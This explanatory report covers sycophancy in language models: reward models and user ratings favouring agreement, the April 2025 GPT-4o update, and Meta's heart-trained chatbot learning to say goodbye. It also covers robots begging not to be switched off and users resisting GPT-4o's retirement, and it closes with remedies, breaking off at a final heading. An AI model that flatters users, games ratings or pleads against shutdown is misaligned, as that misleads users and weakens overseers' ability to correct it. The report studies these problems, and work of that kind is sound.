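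The same process would reduce sycophancy if corrections scored higher than agreement. The effect also depends on the starting model, because if it almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little agreement to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a mistaken user or answers that correct the mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, produced 64 answers of each kind for every question, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on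 the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

These were public reward models, and commercial ones may lean differently. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. Users who give thumbs ratings are judging answers to their own prompts, whereas hired raters usually judge answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues leave this conjecture for others to test.

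### People rate agreeable answers more highly

There is good evidence that raters lean towards agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people talked to one of two chatbots for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives. Both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

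On a seven-point scale, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence and integrity more. But afterwards they were about one point more convinced they had been in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one.

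Cheng and colleagues' interval for the 0.46-point difference in quality ratings implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random person from the sycophantic group would rate the answers higher than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. By this rough calculation, the advantage in the formula is about 0.4, much less than the 1.4 in the worked example. It would not be enough to make up for plainly worse quality, but it could decide between two answers of similar quality.

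Each participant in the experiments received either approval or disapproval from a chatbot. None received a response that acknowledged both sides of the quarrel, which might have scored higher than either. The conflicts people described in the live experiment also had no agreed verdict, so the approving chatbot may have been right in some cases.

Real users' ratings are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*, meaning that they could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' theories that someone was persecuting them. In another, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives. Even the most common severe type, the potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared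 in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, in all three categories. In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. When users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had written, they often expressed regret, and the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. When they had apparently adopted a false belief, the share was above average, so the ratings reflected harm only when users had noticed it.

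These are correlations. A person who asks Claude to make their decisions may rate it highly whatever it answers, and Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same person would have rated a less obliging reply. The share of rated conversations that were worrying rose during 2025, most sharply around June. This is weak evidence that ratings made Claude worse, because users may have become more open about their problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

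### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of ratings affecting a released model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

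The thumbs ratings were only one possible cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward. Its first statement had described thumbs ratings as an established part of training, so the problem may have been how directly the update used them, or the combination of changes. The case is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a released model, but it does not establish how much they contributed.

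It also shows how the same bias can get past a developer's checks. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The measures in such trials include thumbs ratings, the same kind of reaction that OpenAI had trained the model to earn, so if users like flattery, both the training and the test will favour it.

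### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user reactions better, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts. They built a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. They then trained each version on that prediction and two other rewards, one for safety and one for helpfulness, the latter based on expert annotators' choices. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

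| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies, approximate | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Training the model to get hearts increased the number it received. The aggressive version received 28% more than the baseline, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 37%. The moderate version received 9.7% more, but this gain is less certain, with an interval from under 1% to 19%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer.

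The models also learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Han and colleagues found the reason in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often used a heart to close a conversation, as they might say thanks on leaving a shop. The heart may have expressed satisfaction with the whole conversation, but the training credited it to the last message. This is the most direct evidence that a social habit can pass from users into a model's behaviour. No user had asked for more farewells, and the habit had little to do with the quality of the answers. The reward model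 was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

They describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because its zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the usual formula for paired choices, the 0.25-point gap between the baseline and the aggressive version means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss but smaller than a reader might expect from "16%".

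### Does politeness towards the model inflate its ratings?

It is much less clear that people rate a model too kindly out of politeness toward it. A direct test would have people rate identical answers after a courteous or a blunt exchange, but no such experiment seems to have been published. The obvious precedent is a 1999 finding that people rated a computer more kindly when they answered on that same computer, but Heyselaar's repeat of the experiment did not reproduce it.

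Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting replies in a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how people rated their quality. They also found that telling people a reply came from a human raised their quality ratings by 0.64 points, although the text was the same. Beliefs about the author can therefore change a rating, but polite users of a chatbot generally know that they are talking to software, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of their manners.

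Even if politeness does raise ratings, it may not change the next model. Suppose that good manners lead a rater to add k points to every answer. In a paired choice, the addition cancels:

(q₁ + k) − (q₂ + k) = q₁ − q₂.

The constant k also cancels in the later stage of training, because adding it to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the answers' relative probabilities unchanged. Courtesy can change the model only if raters give more of it to some answers than to others, as they might with answers that apologize. The office worker gave a thumbs-up to a reply that contained an apology, and if people regularly reward apologies, training will produce more of them.

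Thumbs and hearts can also cause errors that paired choices avoid, because each rating belongs to a different conversation. If polite users click thumbs-up more often and also tend to receive warmer replies, a reward model may learn to score warm replies higher even though the users' politeness produced the extra thumbs-up. Han and colleagues split a set of paired choices into single ratings and found that a reward model trained on them was only about 3% less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred than one trained on the pairs. But those ratings originally came from comparisons, where being equally polite about both answers doesn't affect the choice, so the test does not rule out this kind of error.

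### What experts, automated graders and written principles change

Users' reactions are only one influence on training. OpenAI says it rewards models for correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec, as well as for whether users like the answers. Meta balanced users' heart reactions against expert judgements. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often generate training data from written specifications or "constitutions" that set out how a model should behave. When software checks the answer, a flattering reply with a wrong result gets no reward.

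These other signals help most when they clearly favour one answer. If two answers are equally correct and safe, even a small weight on charm can determine which one scores higher. In Meta's moderate version, hearts had less than a tenth of the total weight, yet replies containing "bye" became nearly three times as common.

One test of how well this mixture works comes from Anthropic's reward model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answers that scored highest on a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strictly for high scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The reward model lacked the strong preference for them that raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it did not do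 much to reduce them either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

Hired raters have their own preferences. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Experts have an advantage because they rarely judge advice about their own quarrels. An automated grader doesn't get tired or need comforting, but if developers trained it on human choices, it may reproduce any bias in those choices. Written principles make a difference only if they affect the rewards or the tests. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

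Dropping users' reactions altogether would lose information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues this in its title, and an experiment by Liu and colleagues illustrates it. They had a reward model compare a chatbot's first reply with the one it wrote after the user complained. The reward model scored the later reply higher in 25% of cases when given only the original request, and in 58% when also given the complaint. The user knew what was missing from the first reply, which the reward model often could not work out from the request alone.

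For AI agents, the user reaction that influences training may be approval of a plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that tired people approve an agent's plans after only a glance. If developers treat those approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful checking even rarer. They present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it. But in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were usually confident in the solutions where they had missed a silent defect, so a developer who logged their approvals would have counted most of those failures as satisfied users.

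## Sympathy for the model and the willingness to correct or stop it

Someone who feels sorry for a model might notice a problem and let it pass, whereas a tired reviewer may approve an agent's bad plan because they never noticed the problem. Suppose the office worker sees that the second total is wrong too, but the chatbot has just apologised at length and a third complaint feels like bullying. The worker can still spot errors but is less willing to act on them. The same reluctance could affect larger decisions, such as restricting an agent, replacing a model or switching a system off.

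### Switching off a robot that begs

Researchers have studied this reluctance mainly with robots. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) tested whether people hesitate to switch off a robot that seems clever and friendly. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden row of colours, with a robot called iCat. The robot was 38 centimetres tall, had a movable face and was controlled by an experimenter in another room. Depending on the participant, it gave good or poor suggestions, and it either asked kindly whether it could make one or insisted that it was its turn.

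Participants had read that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot started begging to stay on. They switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it stopped. The table gives the average number of seconds from the instruction until the robot was off.

| | Less agreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
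|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 | 34.5 |

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all the delay came before they started. Agreeableness and intelligence both had a statistically significant effect, though intelligence only barely did (p = 0.048). Each group had only eight or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care in interpreting the results. A rough 95% interval for the gap between the longest and shortest averages runs from 3 to 42 seconds. The robot begged in all four groups, so the experiment cannot show how much the begging mattered.

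*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018) varied whether a robot begged to stay on. In the study, 85 people, nearly all students, planned a week's activities and played a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. With half of them, the robot joked and talked about itself, and with the rest it stuck to the task. After about ten minutes, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot responded "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

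Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 13 to 42. Those who switched the robot off took an average of 10 seconds to do so if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not, not counting the time the plea took. Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. A few gave other reasons, such as curiosity about what the robot would do next or fear of doing something wrong.

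Having a friendly conversation with the robot beforehand made no significant difference to whether people switched it off. Among those who heard the plea and switched it off anyway, people who had chatted with the sociable robot took 6.2 seconds, while those who had used the businesslike one took 14.4. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people didn't expect an emotional outburst from a businesslike robot and needed time to make sense of it, which would mean that some of the hesitation came from puzzlement rather than sympathy.

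People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards, but they did not hesitate longer before switching it off. People can evidently feel bad about switching off a machine and still do it promptly. The robot's plea made little difference to people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots.

### How far the robot results carry over

Participants lost nothing by leaving Nao on, so the 30% who did so are not an estimate of how many people would let a harmful system keep running. The wording may also have affected the result. Horstmann's participants heard that they *could* switch the robot off, and on average they rated the announcement about halfway between a request and a free choice. Bartneck's participants were instructed to switch their robot off, and all of them did, even though it begged too. The two experiments differed in other ways, but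 a clear instruction may be enough to overcome most people's sympathy.

Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task or retiring a model altogether is closer to switching off a robot than closing a chatbot's window is. After the window closes, the model goes on answering other people, and the user can usually return to the conversation later. The user also doesn't see a body go limp.

In other respects, language models could have a stronger effect than Nao. Nao had one scripted plea, but a chatbot can write a long appeal using details about the user. It may also produce unscripted text that resembles distress, as Gemma did after repeated rejections. A user who reads rows of crying faces might stop pointing out errors even though errors remain.

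Comparable experiments with language models are hard to find. A good one would have people supervise an agent that makes a serious mistake, and randomize whether the agent begs to continue. Before deciding whether to stop the agent, participants would report any mistake they had noticed, so that researchers could distinguish those who missed the mistake from those who saw it but let the agent continue.

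### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users have resisted the removal of a real model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. It had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April. Many users protested the removal online. Some described losing a friend, while others found the new model cold or complained that the change had disrupted their work. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and the company restored it for them within days.

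Altman wrote soon afterwards that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies. He also said that suddenly removing models users depended on for their work had been a mistake. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but the company retired the model on 13 February.

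The episode shows that users can reverse a developer's decision to remove a model, at least for six months. It is weaker evidence that sympathy for the model caused the reversal. Someone could sign a petition to restore GPT-4o because they fear it will suffer, because they miss its company or because their prompts no longer work. The users who got the model back were also paying customers, so the company had commercial reasons to please them.

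The case also does not show that protests can keep a dangerous model in service. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August because it had a replacement, not because it had declared the model unsafe. In April, it had acted within days against the sycophantic version. Protests might still matter when a model pleases its users and the harm is disputed. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to return to a sycophantic chatbot, so the models that most need correcting may have some of the most loyal defenders.

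### Seeing a mind can bring blame

Belief in a machine's mind does not always lead to sympathy. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) gave 180 people stories based on real incidents in which an AI system did something wrong, such as prioritizing high-status people for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much of a mind the AI had, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

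The AI received about 8% of the responsibility on average. Each additional point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. When Joo separated the two dimensions of mind, experience (the capacity to feel) predicted blame more strongly than agency did. People who thought the AI could feel tended to hold it more responsible, although one might expect them to be protective of it.

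These were correlations, so Joo's second study varied the description of the AI. Some of its 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog, while others read the same story without the personal details. The details raised blame for the AI from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change how much people liked or trusted it.

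Blame for the company rose from 5.6 to 6.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in this study rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI without blaming anyone else less.

In the third study, 101 people again divided 100% of the responsibility, this time for an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. They assigned the AI 10.2% when it was described as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player, and 5.8% without the description. They assigned the company 23.2% with the description and 29.5% without it. Joo counts both differences as significant based on one-sided tests, but the usual two-sided tests give p-values of about 0.09. Participants also read that Tony could make intentional decisions, which comes close to telling them that he was responsible.

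Joo's results are therefore fairly good evidence that people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind, but weak evidence that they blame the company less. Joo advises caution about the second finding because it depended on how participants assigned blame. When shares must add up to 100%, blaming the AI more means blaming someone else less. Even with the human-like descriptions, the AI received less blame than the company.

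Robot experiments have produced similar findings about blame for the machine. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. In another experiment, people gave more of the blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomous behaviour had not contributed to the result.

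Blaming an AI could make people more willing to switch it off, while sympathy would make them less willing. But blame may not improve oversight. If an AI sends vaccines to the wrong people, someone has to find out who chose its rules and who approved them, and switching it off doesn't reveal that. The managers in the BCG experiment who shifted responsibility to an AI employee may have had a similar problem, although that result was uncertain.

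### Anthropic's rules on abuse

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) explains that the company is "highly uncertain" about the models' moral status and wants low-cost ways to reduce any risk to their welfare. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and apparent distress when users persisted with them.

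Claude has instructions to end a conversation only when the user asks, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed. It should not end one if someone may be about to harm themselves or others. After a conversation ends, the user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company announced the rule on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026), the company intends the rule only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and testing and research.

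These exemptions come from the announcement. The policy limits the rule only with the words "sustained and needless", whereas its section on surveillance, for example, lists exceptions. A cautious user who reads only the policy might wonder whether repeatedly telling Claude it is wrong could count as abuse, although Anthropic plainly does not intend that.

Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that Anthropic enforces its policy mainly by having Claude end the conversation, and that the policy does not explicitly mention bans for cruelty. However, Anthropic reserves the right to warn, limit or suspend users for any violation.

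### Caution and control

The case for such rules is that they might prevent harm, since nobody knows whether language models can suffer, and that users lose almost nothing by having to stop insulting a model for no reason. Goa reports that Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 has estimated its own chance at 15–20%. The model's estimate is weak evidence because its training shaped how it describes itself.

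Anthropic's policy forbids cruelty to Claude, but users can still check its answers and reject every one without being cruel. For high-risk uses such as medical advice, the policy requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation and have the authority to change it. If Claude controls potentially dangerous equipment, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time.

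Critics object to the message such rules send. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), a reader's post on the technology site Slashdot, mentions the criticism that the policy treats software as human. Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV have publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Anthropic lists the rule against cruelty to models with rules against bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals, which may encourage readers to think of Claude as a possible victim.

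In their review, Freire and colleagues raise this worry more generally, arguing that how people describe AI systems influences the roles society lets them occupy. They prefer terms such as *agentic tool*, for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy but whose objectives and limits come from people. On this view, users could learn to respect a model's abilities without seeing it as a person whose wishes count.

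A simple inequality shows where the two sides differ. A rule that protects models is worth having if

p × h > c + d × L,

where p is the chance that models can be harmed, h is the harm that the rule would prevent if they can, and c is the inconvenience to users. The last term is the cost to oversight: d is the increase in the chance that someone fails to correct or stop a system when they should, and L is the resulting loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 15%, h is 100, c is 1 and L is 10,000. The rule is then worthwhile only if d is below 0.14%, because

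(0.15 × 100 − 1) / 10,000 = 0.0014.

If the possible losses are large, critics therefore need to show only that the rule makes people slightly more reluctant to intervene. Defenders can reply that most people the rule affects are insulting a chatbot, not supervising a power station, so L is usually small. They can also reply that d may be zero. Nobody seems to have measured it, and the robot experiments offer only a hint. Nao's plea made people less willing to switch it off, but a friendly conversation beforehand did not, so courtesy may affect control less than a system's pleas do.

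Claude's ability to end a conversation affects control more directly, because it lets the model stop the user. In principle, Claude could mistake a persistent and justified correction for abuse. The user could still edit an earlier message or open a new chat, so they would probably just lose some time. Goa reports that Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders cannot check how often it makes that mistake.

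## Ways to keep tone out of answers, reviews and ratings

People can limit these effects and still thank chatbots, since most remedies change only the text that reaches the model, what a reviewer sees before judging, or the questions on a rating form. Researchers have tested the remedies for answers most thoroughly, though mainly against the influence of users' stated opinions, which tend to change answers more than leaving out "please" does.

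### Asking instead of asserting

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are less sycophantic when users ask a question than when they assert the same claim. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, used 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions, from a plain statement to "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all the questions and assertions, and two models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on that scale. Scores rose with the certainty the user expressed.

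The researchers then had models rewrite assertions as questions before answering. In one version, the same model rewrote the message and answered it. In the other, a separate model rewrote it, so the answering model received only the question. The table compares both versions with an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic".

| Remedy | Estimate (log-odds) | Odds of a more sycophantic score |
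|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | – |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | divided by 1.9 |
| Same model rewrites, then answers | 0.16 | divided by 2.6 |
| Separate model rewrites | −0.55 | divided by 5.4 |

The last column is calculated from the differences between the estimates. For the separate model, e^(1.13 + 0.55) ≈ 5.4, so the odds that a reply scores above any given level are about a fifth of what they were.

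Some of this improvement may come from how sycophancy was measured, because a question contains no opinion for the model to endorse. Most replies were only mildly sycophantic to begin with (the median score was 1 out of 15). The questions had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether rewriting makes replies more accurate. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user meant.

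A question helps much less if the user states a preference first. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" drew 24 points more agreement than the question alone, and agreement rose in 105 of the models.

Sounding unsure did not solve the problem either. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". A model can accept that either name might be better, so "maybe" is easier to agree with, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that certainty increases sycophancy. A wording that limited this reading reduced the gap to 21 points. On factual questions, hedging did make a user's suggestion less influential. Leaving out the preference or suggestion avoids the problem in both cases.

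### Presenting the claim as someone else's

Another suggestion is to write "they believe" instead of "I believe". In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models exam questions along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. In a further test, sycophancy averaged 13.6% higher with first-person than with third-person wording.

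The effect was weaker in the newer models that Dubois and colleagues tested. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" divided the odds of a more sycophantic score by about 1.3, while simply telling the model not to be sycophantic divided them by 2.0 in the same test.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Matter Who You Are* that post-training teaches a model to accommodate whoever it is addressing, which may explain why crediting an opinion to a friend has a weak effect. When they trained a model on conversations in which the user was always labelled "John", it became about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John. Crediting an opinion to a friend separates it from the user, but the model is still addressing the user. The researchers measured internal activity in only two families of small models.

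The choice of third party also matters. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,600 factual questions, with suggested answers worded in 21 ways. The models got 57% right with no suggestion. Crediting a wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, but crediting it to ChatGPT lowered it less. The worst wording was "We think the answer is X", which cut accuracy to 28%. A friendly user could easily write "we", although Seo and colleagues note that it may also change the task by implying that the model has already agreed.

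Hiding one's opinion has a cost, because users are sometimes right. In the same experiment, correct suggestions fixed 53% of the models' wrong answers, while incorrect ones spoiled 20% of their right answers. By a rough calculation from these and the other average rates, a suggestion adds about 20 points to accuracy when it is right and removes about 7 when it is wrong. It therefore helps overall if it is right more than

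7 / (20 + 7) ≈ 26%

of the time. This assumes that users are as likely to be right about questions the model knows as about those it doesn't. Someone who wants an independent check should hold back their view at first, but someone with good evidence should supply it. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that grounding, which usually means giving a model reference material to work from, reduced sycophancy on medical questions.

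*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* also tested giving the model a third-person role, with a prompt telling it to reason as someone called Andrew during a five-round debate. Qwen2.5-7B then held its assigned position for an average of 4.02 rounds, up from 0.83. The reported improvement of "up to 63.8%" matches this gain of 3.19 rounds as a share of the five rounds. GPT-4o improved only from 4.67 to 4.83, and results were mixed on questions with false premises. As *FIGS* (2026) points out, the user in these debates never gives a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score.

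### Instructions, training and fresh conversations

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is easy but unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that, on contested yes-or-no questions, the instruction made some models less sycophantic and others more so. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such an instruction on disputes involving the user. It had little effect on a small Qwen model, but it made GPT-4.1 favour the other party.

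Bhalla and Gligorić got better results by having models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. They supplied ten worked examples of this reasoning. Their measure compares how often a model says "yes" when the user hints at "yes" and when the user hints at "no":

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" after a "yes" hint / share of "yes" after a "no" hint).

For Claude Opus 4.6 with strongly worded hints, S fell from 1.40 to 0.02. The model had been about 25 times as likely to say "yes" after a "yes" hint, but with the method the hint made almost no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to answer against strong hints, and the method slightly strengthened that tendency. The method takes longer and costs more than a direct answer because the model has to write out several steps.

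Developers can instead train a model to give the same answer whether or not a message contains an irrelevant cue, such as a user's wrong guess. In consistency training, the model answers a prompt without the cue, then learns to give that answer when the cue is added. James Chua and colleagues reported in 2024 that the method reduced biased reasoning in GPT-3.5 Turbo by 86% on new tasks, and by an average of 37% for kinds of bias not included in the training. Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar method in 2025 to reduce sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

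Both groups trained models on cues such as suggested answers, so their results do not show that the method works for politeness. A developer could apply it to tone by pairing neutral prompts with polite and rude versions. The cue must be irrelevant to the answer, because training that also taught the model to ignore users' evidence would produce the stubbornness that Ma and colleagues found.

Users can check an answer in a fresh conversation with memory switched off, which removes earlier opinions, complaints and apologies. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Rewriting the user's message worked best when the answering model had not received the original, and several models became more sycophantic when they had a profile of the user. The same model can still repeat a mistake in a fresh conversation, so two matching answers are weaker evidence than an answer supported by a source.

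### Helping reviewers catch errors

Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies make a named person accountable for each AI agent and set minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions. They tested neither measure. Wiles told HCAMag that she would read an email drafted by ChatGPT before sending it because "it has my name at the bottom".

Lawyers' experience suggests that naming someone as responsible for a piece of work does not always ensure that they check it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations invented by AI. Some of those lawyers did not check what they filed, even though they were professionally responsible for it. But we can't tell from these cases how many other lawyers did check because they were responsible.

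Describing the system as a tool takes almost no effort, but it had no average benefit in the AI-employee experiment. It may help at companies that already list AI agents on their organisation charts.

General warnings are also easy to add but seem to do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis, and some saw the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warning did not change how they used its advice. In another study, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. More specific warnings seem to work better. In experiments across three domains, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately.

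If reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer, that answer shouldn't shape their first judgement. In a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, including one where people made their own decision before seeing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with only showing explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

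Deciding before seeing a model's advice was not enough to make people use it well in a larger experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025), separate from their study of sycophantic chatbots. In it, 400 people answered law-school reasoning questions or estimated quantities, then saw the advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with highlighting, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. These changes reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally did not make people better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. That can happen if people become more suspicious of all advice, good or bad.

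Some teams hide the AI's answer from people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, and did not show the same signs of over-reliance. This approach only suits work that people can divide into parts, and they lose some of the help that a correct answer would give them.

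The evidence for showing sources is better than the evidence for showing explanations. Blanchard and colleagues found that citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier, whereas explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Uncertainty displays can also help, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, caution that current language models cannot reliably estimate their own uncertainty. A display based on poor estimates could lead reviewers to check the wrong sentences.

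Any trial of these remedies should count false alarms as well as missed errors, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends. Suppose a company reviews 100 budget summaries, each with 11 correct figures and one wrong one. A stern warning raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 70%, but also raises the share of correct figures questioned from 2% to 7%. The company catches ten more errors but gets 55 more false alarms. The warning has made reviewers more suspicious but little better at telling right figures from wrong ones.

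### Changing what ratings measure

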